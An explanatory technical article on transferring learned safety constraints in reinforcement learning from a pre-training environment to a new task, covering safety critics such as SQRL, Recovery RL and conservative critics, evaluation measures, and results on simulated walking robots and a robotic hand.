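# Carrying learned safety constraints from a pre-training environment to a new task

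## What does it mean to learn safety in one environment and use it in another?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Errors do no harm in a video game, but a walking robot that tries a bad step may fall and break. Researchers have therefore proposed splitting the training into two stages. The agent first learns what is dangerous in a place where failures do no lasting harm, such as a simulator or a supervised laboratory. It then uses that knowledge while it learns a different task, in which failures matter. Whether the knowledge still holds in the second task depends on what has changed between the two.

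In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk at 0.3 metres per second, and tolerated its falls while it learned. They then changed the task and tried to minimise falls. In one version the robot had to walk at 0.4 metres per second, and in another its feet had 25 per cent more friction. The higher speed changes what earns reward and the extra friction changes how the body responds to the same motor command, but a fall is a failure in both versions. Both stages ran in simulation, so falls in the second stage only stood in for damage to a real machine.

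The same problem arises with physical robots. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, in one simulator, then continued training it under different physics, in a second simulator and on the robot itself. With ordinary continued training, the trotting robot failed an average of 14.25 times per run. A filter that hands control to a recovery routine before the robot tips over reduced this to 7.5, and their full method, which also restricts how much of the network can change, reduced it to zero. They deliberately made the starting behaviour fragile, so a sturdier one would probably have failed less often under ordinary training.

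### Rewards, costs and failures

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. It has a set of states $S$ (for a robot, roughly its posture and velocity), a set of actions $A$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and depend partly on mass and friction. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step on the task, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

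Safety needs a signal of its own. The simplest is a failure indicator $I(s)$, which returns 1 in an unsafe state, such as a fallen robot, and 0 elsewhere. A cost function $c(s,a)$ is more general, since it can take graded values and depend on the action. Adding a cost function and a budget $d$ to an MDP gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

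One could instead subtract a large number from the reward whenever the robot falls. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first appeared in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki explain that such a penalty may well produce a cautious policy, but the remaining probability of failure is unknown and can't be limited. They give the example of a chemical plant that may explode, where it seems inappropriate to express the explosion in units of yield, especially when lives are at stake.

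The limit on a separate cost is easy to interpret when the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, an episode (one attempt at the task) ends at the first failure, and there is no discounting. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of failing, and a budget of 0.1 allows one failed episode in ten. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the budget this way. With graded costs, a policy may commit a few unsafe acts in an episode and still count as safe. In either case, "safe" means staying within the budget on average, which is weaker than never failing.

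### The pre-training environment and the target task

Srinivasan and colleagues write the two stages as two tuples:

$$T_{\text{pre}} = \langle S, A, P_{\text{pre}}, r_{\text{pre}}, \mu_{\text{pre}}, I \rangle$$

$$T_{\text{target}} = \langle S, A, P_{\text{target}}, r_{\text{target}}, \mu_{\text{target}}, I \rangle$$

The dynamics, reward function and starting states have subscripts because they may change, while the states, actions and definition of failure stay the same. For the Minitaur, the higher speed changes only $r$ and the extra friction changes only $P$. In the target task the agent maximises $r_{\text{target}}$ while keeping its probability of being in an unsafe state below a threshold, both throughout training and in the finished policy. This is demanding because, as *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) points out, a standard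 algorithm for CMDPs finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

The pre-training environment exists because an agent without prior knowledge cannot meet the requirement. If its only information about danger is an indicator that changes from 0 to 1 when it fails, it has to fail a few times before it can learn anything about failure, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues observe. Some of those failures can happen in the pre-training environment instead of in the new task.

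Other formulations differ in which entries are fixed and which can change. In Yang and colleagues' version, the pre-training environment has costs but no task reward, and it must preserve the safety-relevant part of the dynamics. The state sets may differ if a mapping turns each target state into a pre-training state without losing safety-relevant information. For instance, a robot may observe its goal only in the target task. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) keeps the mapping but drops the assumption about dynamics. It replaces the single $P_{\text{target}}$ with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition dynamics, any of which the target might have.

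*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) also lets the definition of failure vary. One of its target tasks is to drive a wider car than any in pre-training. A position on the road that is harmless for a narrow car can put a wide car's wheels over the edge, so the set of unsafe states changes along with the dynamics. This seems closer to practice than a fixed $I$, although a fixed definition is reasonable for a walking robot, where failure means falling over.

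### What the agent can carry over

The safety knowledge can be a cost function, a safety critic or a safe policy. These differ in how much they encode about the old environment.

A cost function marks which states and actions are bad, and together with a budget it forms a constraint. A robot lying on the ground has failed whether it was walking fast or slowly, and whether the floor was slippery or rough. As long as the definition of failure stays fixed, the cost function depends on neither the reward nor the dynamics. This independence is one attraction of CMDPs, which *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) says "cleanly separate task goals from safety considerations".

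The drawback of a cost function is that it contains little information. It marks a fall but not the stumble three steps earlier, so an agent that starts with only this function still has to discover which actions lead to a fall. Engineers can often write the function themselves. When that is difficult, researchers try to infer it from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour.

A safety critic supplies the missing foresight. It is a learned function that estimates, for a state and an action, the discounted probability of a later failure if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. Srinivasan and colleagues define it recursively:

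$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

The risk value is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the expected risk value at the next step multiplied by the safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. An agent can then reject any action whose estimated risk exceeds a safety threshold.

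This formula doesn't include the reward function, which is why a critic looks like a good candidate for transfer to a new task. But it does depend on the dynamics, through the draw of the next state $s'$, and on the policy, through the draw of the next action $a'$. A robot leaning far forward is in much less danger if its policy can recover, so the same lean gets different values under different policies. The reward therefore still affects the critic indirectly, because it shapes the policy.

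Daneshmand and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a change in dynamics can matter, though they tested an ordinary critic, which predicts reward rather than failure. When they froze the critic and moved the robot to different physics, its prediction loss stayed at 0.2, compared with 0.007 when they let it adapt, and the policy trained with the frozen critic never learned a good gait. A safety critic averages over the same transitions, so it should be prone to the same error. The group explicitly warns of this and reports that attempts to learn the safe region purely in simulation were often ineffective. Their own filter relies on a human-designed safe region.

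A safe policy contains the most information, since it specifies what to do as well as what to avoid. It also depends on everything in its training, including the dynamics, costs, reward and available observations. For example, a policy that walks safely at 0.3 metres per second has learned to keep that speed as well as to stay safe. Researchers can reduce this dependence by choosing what to include in training. Yang and colleagues leave out the task reward, so that no particular goal shapes the policy. Daneshmand and colleagues train their recovery policy only to return the robot to a stable stance, under varied masses, frictions and external forces, and then use it for both trotting and jumping. Neither policy can perform the target task, but either can serve as a guide that takes control in risky moments while a new policy, the student, learns.

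### How to tell whether the transfer worked

The most direct measure is the cumulative number of failures during training on the target task. These are the failures a robot's operator would have to pay for, but their number grows with the length of training, so only runs of equal length can be compared fairly. Zero-shot cost is the total cost the transferred policy incurs when it is run in the target task without further training.

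Four other measures compare an agent that has prior knowledge with one that learns from scratch. Yang and colleagues adapted them from general research on transfer learning, and Zubia and colleagues gave them exact definitions. The safety jump-start compares costs at the very beginning:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c(\tau) - c(\tau')}{c(\tau')}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the first trajectory of the agent with prior knowledge, $\tau'$ the first trajectory of the agent without it, and $c(\cdot)$ the discounted cost of a trajectory or the budget $d$, whichever is larger. Suppose that the budget is 8, that the newcomer runs up a cost of 400, and that the agent with prior knowledge runs up 40. The jump-start is then −90 per cent. Lower is better, and Zubia and colleagues treat −100 per cent as a fully safe transfer. Strictly, their formula only approaches that figure, because any cost below the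 budget counts as the budget; in this example the best possible score is −98 per cent.

The difference in time to safety compares how long the two agents take to become safe. Each agent's time to safety is the number of the first trajectory from which its cost stays within the budget for good. The difference is the time for the agent trained from scratch minus the time for the transferred agent. The return jump-start and the difference in time to optimum make the same two comparisons for reward.

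The same transfer can look good on one of these measures, such as time to safety, and worse on another, such as final performance. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transferred learned safety information between two simulated navigation tasks, from pressing buttons to reaching a goal. With that information frozen, the agent satisfied its constraint sooner than an agent trained from scratch, but the agent trained from scratch performed better in the end because unsafe states were distributed differently in the two tasks. Letting the transferred information adapt kept the early advantage and matched the final performance of the agent trained from scratch.

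A policy can also score well on safety measures by doing nothing. A robot that stands still does not fall, so its cumulative failures and zero-shot cost are both zero under almost any friction or mass. Zubia and colleagues note that in many environments this policy is safe across the whole uncertainty set but has no value for training another agent, because its trajectories contain no experience of the task. A guide that takes somewhat more risk may even lead to a lower total cost if the student learns faster from it. They therefore look for the guide with the best safety jump-start under the worst dynamics, on the condition that the difference in time to optimum stays above a set value. They also reward the guide for covering distance while it trains.

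Safety figures from a simulator may not match those from a physical robot. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compared three policies in simulation and on a physical arm, in twelve matched combinations of policy and condition with 30 attempts each. Task success rates in the two settings were closely correlated (0.91), but safety violation rates showed almost no correlation (0.09), although the same kinds of accident occurred in both. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and these policies had learned from examples rather than by reinforcement. Even so, a failure rate from a simulated target task is better used to compare methods than to predict the failure rate on hardware.

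### From one task to two

Early work on learned risk estimated the risk and used the estimate within a single task. Geibel and Wysotzki, for example, learned the probability of entering an error state while controlling a tank that feeds a distillation column, and used it to control that same tank. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that this approach requires the agent to visit error states repeatedly, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, before it can estimate how likely they are.

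Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, approached safety through reversibility. Alongside the main policy, they trained a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting state and takes over whenever its estimated chance of a successful return falls too low. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold for this takeover cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. Here too, both policies learned together in one environment.

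Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that earlier work had not considered how easily a safe policy adapts to new but related domains. They took several solved tasks with the same states, actions and dynamics but different rewards, identified actions that were bad in all of them, and steered the agent away from those actions in the next task. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues made the two-stage problem a research setting called "safety-critical adaptation". The same year, Srinivasan and colleagues applied a learned failure estimate to tasks with modified rewards or dynamics, noting that earlier risk-estimation and backup-policy methods had not attempted this. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) still uses the division into source and target,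 applying it to cars that change lanes, on the grounds that the practice a policy needs to adapt to the target is a substantial safety risk.

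## How does a safety critic carry safety into a new task?

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, or SQRL. In the pre-training environment, the agent learns both a policy for an easier or safer version of the task and a safety critic. It carries both into the target task, where it keeps training the policy on the new reward. Before each step, it discards any action that the critic rates as too risky.

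### What the critic estimates

Unrolling the critic's recursive definition over an episode that ends at step $T$ gives

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t) = I(s_t) + (1-I(s_t)) \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,t'-t}\, I(s_{t'})\big].$$

An episode stops at the first failure, so at most one term of the sum can be nonzero. A failure that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead gives a risk of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k$, and one with a 50 per cent chance of happening then gives half of that.

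SQRL uses dynamic programming to work out the risk of each step from the risk of the next one, so it can mark the stumble that leads to a fall. An ordinary classifier trained to tell unsafe states from safe ones would be simpler, but like a cost function, it would mark only the fall. With a safety discount of 0.7, an action that is certain to make the robot fall at the next step has a risk of 0.7, an action that is certain to lead to that point has a risk of 0.49, and the risk is multiplied by 0.7 again for each earlier step.

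A robot has too many states to list in a table, so a neural network approximates the critic. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the recursive definition, known as the Bellman equation. A delayed copy of the network provides the estimate for the next step, so the training target does not change at every update.

If the pre-training data contained no failures, $I$ would always be 0, and a critic that returned 0 for every action would fit the data perfectly. It would then allow every action in the target task. The failures should also be varied, since a critic trained only on examples of the robot falling forwards has little basis for predicting sideways falls. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions random as well as for doing the task.

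### Masking risky actions

The agent applies the critic by masking. It gives zero probability to every action whose estimated risk exceeds the safety threshold $\epsilon$ and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The critic rates their risks at 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02, and the threshold is 0.1. Masking removes the first action. The other two had a combined probability of 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 raises their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The average risk of the agent's next action falls from 0.153 to 0.056.

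Masking removes the policy's most probable action but leaves the relative probabilities of the other two unchanged. This makes masking attractive for transfer, because a new reward can freely change the policy's action probabilities while the critic only limits which actions are available.

Masking also changes what the critic ought to learn, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the critic learned from all of the agent's experience, including the random actions from early in training, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous because reckless ones often followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on the masked policy's behaviour, so it estimates the risk of an action given that the critic will also constrain the actions that follow.

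In the three-action example, the risk of an earlier action that is certain to lead to that state depends on whether the agent will then use a mask. Without the mask, the risk is 0.7 × 0.153, or 0.107, and the agent must reject the action. With the mask, the risk is 0.7 × 0.056, or 0.039, and the action is acceptable.

### The two training phases

During pre-training, the agent alternates between improving its policy and its critic. For a set number of steps, it acts in the pre-training environment, stores the transitions in a large replay buffer and updates the policy with SAC. It then runs a few complete episodes with the masked policy, stores them in a second, smaller buffer and updates the critic from that buffer. The smaller buffer holds recent behaviour, so the critic learns about the current policy rather than earlier, less capable ones.

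At this stage the agent also looks for actions whose estimated risk is only just below the threshold. In the example, it would favour the action with a risk of 0.08 over the one with 0.02. Actions near the threshold give the most information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, and failures are acceptable in the pre-training environment.

Fine-tuning on the target task starts from the pre-trained policy and an empty replay buffer, and all new data come from the masked policy. When there are infinitely many actions, the agent can't check them all, so it samples a batch from its policy, discards those above the risk threshold and picks among the rest, favouring actions with higher probability under the policy. If no action passes, it takes the least risky one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning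 reward for the rest of the episode.

The policy also gets a new objective. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the policy, it is

$$J_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{safe}} - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a')\big)\big].$$

The first term is the reward for the new task, and the second is SAC's bonus for randomness. In the third term, $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. It grows while the policy's average risk is above the threshold and shrinks while the risk is below it. In the three-action example, the unmasked policy has an average risk of 0.153, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so $\nu$ would grow.

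The mask would block the risky action even without this term. The term trains the policy to stop proposing it, so the mask removes fewer candidates and the agent is less likely to run out of acceptable ones.

### How far ahead the critic reaches

For most of their experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues set the safety discount to 0.7 and the threshold to 0.1. With these values, an action that is certain to lead to failure in six steps scores $0.7^6 = 0.118$, and the agent rejects it. If the failure is seven steps ahead, the action scores $0.7^7 = 0.082$, and the agent allows it. By comparison, an episode for the Minitaur robot lasts up to 500 steps.

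The threshold therefore does not limit the probability of failing during an episode. If an action is certain to make the robot fail seven steps later, the critic rates its risk at only 8 per cent. If the failure has a probability of one half, the threshold can catch it no more than four steps ahead.

This does no harm as long as the robot can still save itself six steps before a fall. It becomes a problem if the robot has to act earlier, as a machine with a lot of momentum might. At the higher speed of a new target task, the robot could need to act before the critic can detect the danger, even if the critic was adequate in pre-training.

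A higher discount would extend the range. At 0.99, the same threshold would catch an inevitable failure more than 200 steps away. But it would also make the critic's risk estimates less sharp. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of critic on simulated navigation tasks and plotted its estimates for several discounts. With a higher discount, the estimated risk rose more gradually towards an obstacle, which gave earlier warning. When the discount was too high, the risk spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. The settings they chose also have short ranges, as shown in the last column of this table (calculated from the other two).

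| Setting | Safety discount | Safety threshold | Furthest certain failure that leads to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, 2D navigation | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, lifting a block near a moving arm (planned recovery) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
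| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

Srinivasan and colleagues tune the discount and the threshold during pre-training, because trying out values in the target task would cause failures. They also describe both values as specific to the task and environment. This is awkward for transfer, because the agent enters the new task with settings that suited the old one and has no safe way to check them.

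### Where the implementation departs from the theory

In theory, the next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation comes from the masked policy. In the implementation, the agent collects its episodes with the masked policy but draws $a'$ from the unmasked policy. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is too pessimistic early in training and wrongly rejects most of the safe actions that would lead to more reward.

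In the three-action example, this choice means using the risk of 0.107 instead of 0.039. The finished critic should therefore be more cautious than the theory calls for, because it rates an agent without a mask. It also differs slightly from the critic in the paper's safety theorem.

It is less clear whether the critic keeps learning in the target task. The published fine-tuning algorithm takes the critic as an input and updates only the policy and the two weights, $\alpha$ and $\nu$. Read literally, it keeps the critic frozen. But Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a safety layer that can adapt online in parallel with the policy, and one of their proofs uses a critic recomputed for each new policy.

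The paper reports one relevant comparison, on the Minitaur, with and without online training of the critic. According to the text, online training gave a much higher reward during fine-tuning because it corrected an overly pessimistic critic, but the plot's caption mentions only failure rates during pre-training. Online updates are therefore an option that probably helps the robot earn reward, but the paper doesn't show that the main results depended on them.

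A frozen safety critic still estimates risk for the pre-training dynamics and an earlier policy, even as the agent's policy changes. Online updates can correct these estimates, but they need data from the target task, where the agent can only add examples of failure by having the failures the method was supposed to prevent.

### Adding a recovery policy

In SQRL, a single policy must both earn reward and stay safe. When the mask rejects an action, the replacement comes from the same policy's other proposals. If the new reward has led the policy to propose only bad options, the least risky of them may still be bad. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. Whenever it proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the safety threshold, a recovery policy, trained to minimize estimated risk, acts in its place.

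The swap creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes a step forward and the recovery policy steps back instead. If the agent stored this as a step back, the task policy would never learn what its proposal leads to and might keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the outcome under the proposed action, as if stepping forward had moved the robot back. The task policy can then learn that trying to enter a dangerous area makes no progress on the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

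The critic and the recovery policy first learn from data collected before the agent starts the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected this data by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task that involved lifting a red block without toppling the blocks around it, they used 20,000 transitions, of which only 363 contained a violation. Even 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. Skipping pre-training made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training did far less harm. This suggests that a frozen critic can work adequately, at least when the environment stays the same, as it did here.

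In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best earlier method. The comparison included the researchers' own version of SQRL, with a critic trained on the same data. They chose the discount and threshold to suit Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, which may have widened the gap.

The recovery policy could carry over unchanged to a task with a new reward, because it was never trained on the old one. A change in dynamics would be a bigger problem for this design than for SQRL in one respect, because the recovery policy can become outdated as well as the critic.

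Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. It was in control for 95 to 98 per cent of violations in the block-lifting task and 83 to 86 per cent in the maze. It was in control for none on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, because the critic had missed the danger. In the other two tasks the critic usually flagged the danger, but recovery failed or began too late, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. The researchers find these flagged cases somewhat encouraging, because an agent that notices danger but can't escape it could still call a human supervisor.

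*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a safety policy can take over too late. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the safety policy replaced a goal-seeking policy when the estimated danger was high, and every mistake happened after the switch. In a typical failure, the agent's several critics gave very different estimates just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. One proposed remedy is to keep training the safety policy while the agent explores.

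### Overestimating risk on purpose

If a critic misses a danger, the robot may break, while a false alarm costs only some reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their conservative safety critic, $Q_C$, to overestimate risk. To the squared error from the Bellman equation they add the term

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

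where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the overestimation. Because training minimises this term, it pushes the risk estimate down for actions in the data and up for actions that the current policy would choose. If the policy behaves as the data do, the two effects cancel out. If it favours an action that is rare in the data, the estimated risk of that action goes up.

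A new reward leads the policy to try actions that were rare or absent in pre-training. SQRL's critic estimates their risk from what it learned about similar actions, and the estimate may be too low. A conservative critic would tend to rate them as dangerous until the agent has collected data on them. But the new task may depend on those actions, and blocking them also prevents the agent from collecting data that could show they are safe.

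Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer, because their agent learns the critic during the task. In their closest experiment, which used a simulated car, they provided 1,000 examples marked as safe or unsafe before training began. All the methods failed less often with these examples, and theirs improved markedly.

Their threshold isn't fixed either. At the start of each round of training, the agent sets it to

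$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V}_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable number of failures per episode and $\hat{V}_C$ is the average number in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an allowance of 0.05 and a recent average of 0.03, the threshold is only 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the allowance, it becomes negative and no true probability can pass. The agent draws up to 100 candidates and executes the least risky, even if several have passed. This is stricter than SQRL, where the policy's own preferences decide among the safe candidates. In a new task, a threshold of this kind would tighten by itself after a bad start, whereas SQRL's stays where pre-training left it.

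If the critic overestimates danger so much that it rejects every candidate, the agent would keep drawing new ones forever and never act, so the researchers stop it at 100 draws. Early in training, this cap breaks their theoretical guarantee. They saw quite a few failures even with the allowance set to zero, mainly because a critic that has just started learning makes large errors. After about 500 episodes, average failures quickly dropped below the chosen limit.

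A critic trained beforehand could cover those early episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) directly compares a pre-trained critic with one learned during the task. The critic rates options, which are short routines of several actions. On a large simulated map, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations. An agent that learned the critic during the task had 87 and 83 per cent fewer violations than the two baselines without such a critic that also solved the task consistently.

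### Later critics

Several recent designs look ahead explicitly instead of using a discount. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot walks under disturbances until it falls, and the algorithm saves the states from the last 150 steps before each fall. It trains a recovery policy starting from these states, then runs the policy from each one and records whether the robot recovers. The safety critic is a classifier trained on these outcomes. A critic can therefore learn foresight without dynamic programming, provided that its labels come from observing what happens next. A failed recovery counts the same whether the robot falls immediately or later, so the critic's warning doesn't weaken when the fall is further in the future. But the method requires putting the robot back into hundreds of near-falls, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a real machine.

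*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a walking robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps. It combines several such critics and favours the more pessimistic estimates. When the predicted safety is too low, a filter changes the proposed action as little as possible instead of discarding it. In simulation, the method reduced catastrophic failures under noisy actions, pushes and changes of terrain, while rewards remained competitive.

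SQRL's critic returns only a risk estimate, so the agent can't tell whether a risk of 0.05 is based on thousands of similar cases or none. In *SEVI* (2026), the critic also estimates its own uncertainty, and the agent checks both estimates before it executes an action. This could be useful after a transfer, when unfamiliar states are common. *SEVI* compares this method with a baseline that uses SQRL's kind of critic and the same recovery controller, so that only the rule for accepting an action differs.

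*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* questions the use of the critic as a filter, because an agent that fails often early on can learn to overestimate risk and stop exploring. Its agent instead learns a model that predicts how many steps separate a state from danger, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input that it can learn to use or discount. The model learns from all of the agent's past experience because, according to the paper, data from many different policies make it more useful for other tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided using all past experience for fear of pessimism, but pessimism does less harm in an input than in a filter that can forbid actions.

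Control engineers have another kind of safety critic, based on reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can be kept out of. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as a baseline. It is trained without regard to the task, across the whole range of conditions in which the system is supposed to operate. A new reward should therefore affect this critic less than it affects SQRL's, whose estimates depend on a policy that was learning a particular task. This advantage does not extend to new dynamics unless the training conditions already included them.

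## How well did transferred safety work in the first robot simulations?

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated machines: a point that moves across a plane, the Minitaur, and a robotic hand with 24 joints. They counted the failures while each machine learned its target task.

### The tasks and the comparison methods

In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a fixed goal. The direct route is a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and random noise in the agent's actions can push it off. Going around the pits takes longer but avoids that risk. The Minitaur's target tasks are again a higher speed and more friction under its feet. The hand must turn a cube without dropping it. In pre-training it learns a quarter turn in each of four directions, and the target task adds an eighth of a turn.

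| Task | Pre-training | Target | Steps per episode | Pre-training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation past lava | not specified | not specified | 30 | 50,000 |
| Minitaur, faster | 0.3 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 500 | 500,000 |
| Minitaur, more friction | friction 1 | friction 1.25 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Cube in hand | 90° turn | 135° turn | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Srinivasan and colleagues' results show that the critic can prevent falls, but they reveal little about transfer because the paper doesn't explain how the two versions of the navigation task differ.

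The Minitaur's reward depends on its target speed $v_{\text{goal}}$, its actual speed $v$ and a term $acc$ that measures how abruptly its motor commands change. The published formula is

$$r = v_{\text{goal}} + |v_{\text{goal}} - v| - 0.01\,acc.$$

With a target speed of 0.4 and no penalty for abrupt commands, a robot that stood still would earn 0.8 per step, and one that walked at exactly that speed would earn 0.4. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, since with a minus sign the two robots would earn 0 and 0.4, which fits the task.

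The researchers compared SQRL with five other methods and trained all of them in the same two stages. The simplest was SAC, the algorithm underneath SQRL, without a safety critic. Worst cases policy gradients (WCPG) learns a distribution over future rewards and optimises the predicted worst case. Ensemble SAC trains ten reward critics to form a cautious estimate. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a penalty based on the constraint to the policy's objective. Risk-sensitive Q-learning, which follows Geibel and Wysotzki, started from SQRL's pre-trained policy and used the safety critic's estimate as a penalty in training instead of as a mask.

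### Falls and dropped cubes

All the methods eventually learned a good policy for the navigation task, but only SQRL was safe while it learned, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent. In the faster Minitaur task, Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL fell about 5 per cent of the time during learning and SAC about three times as often. The listed 500,000 steps of fine-tuning make at least 1,000 episodes, so if these rates are shares of episodes, SQRL fell at least 50 times and SAC at least 150 times. SQRL's lower rate is a large improvement, but 50 falls could still wreck a physical robot.

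SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety policy as overly cautious for this task. A larger turn probably requires some grips that a critic trained on smaller turns would rate as dangerous, although they did not test this explanation.

On the Minitaur, SQRL mostly explored safe behaviour and learned faster and more steadily than SAC. SAC's reward repeatedly dropped sharply during fine-tuning, mainly because it tried unsafe policies that ended episodes early. A robot that falls at step 50 misses the reward and practice from the remaining 450 steps.

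Because SQRL and SAC both kept their pre-trained policies, learning to walk beforehand can't alone explain SQRL's advantage. But SQRL's critic was also active during pre-training, so the two robots started the target task with different policies. The risk-sensitive method started from SQRL's policy, so comparing it with SQRL would show whether a mask prevents more failures than a penalty, but the written results don't include its failure rate.

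The researchers also don't state how many times they repeated each experiment. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition matters in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, by training eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, 20 times each. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a final score was about ±90 per cent of the mean after two runs, ±40 per cent after three and ±22 per cent after five. If SQRL's results varied by similar amounts, three runs would put its fall rate between 3 and 7 per cent and SAC's between 9 and 21 per cent, so the difference would be convincing. With two runs, the ranges would overlap heavily. This is only a rough guide, since the algorithms and tasks were different. In two of the benchmark's tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results that the next 17 contradicted.

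Thananjeyan and colleagues, a group that included two of SQRL's authors, compared SQRL with Recovery RL by running each method ten times on each of six simulated tasks. In general, the older methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but committed many more violations. SQRL's performance depended strongly on the starting value of the weight on its safety term, which the researchers tuned heavily for each task. Like the safety threshold, this weight can't be tuned safely in a target task. Because the environment stayed the same, the comparison tests how well SQRL uses its critic, but not how well the critic transfers.

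SQRL's reported failure rates also exclude pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues plot those failures separately and find that SQRL was safer there too. Pre-training took as many steps as fine-tuning for the Minitaur and twice as many for the hand. Excluding it is reasonable if it takes place in a simulator, where falls do no damage. On a physical robot, someone has to repair the damage from those falls too, and SQRL's benefit depends on how many later tasks reuse the same critic.

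### More friction and random physics

The friction task is the only one that isolates a known change in dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude from it that SQRL works even when the dynamics change, but they give no separate fall rate for it in the text. The 5 per cent figure comes from the robot that had to walk faster.

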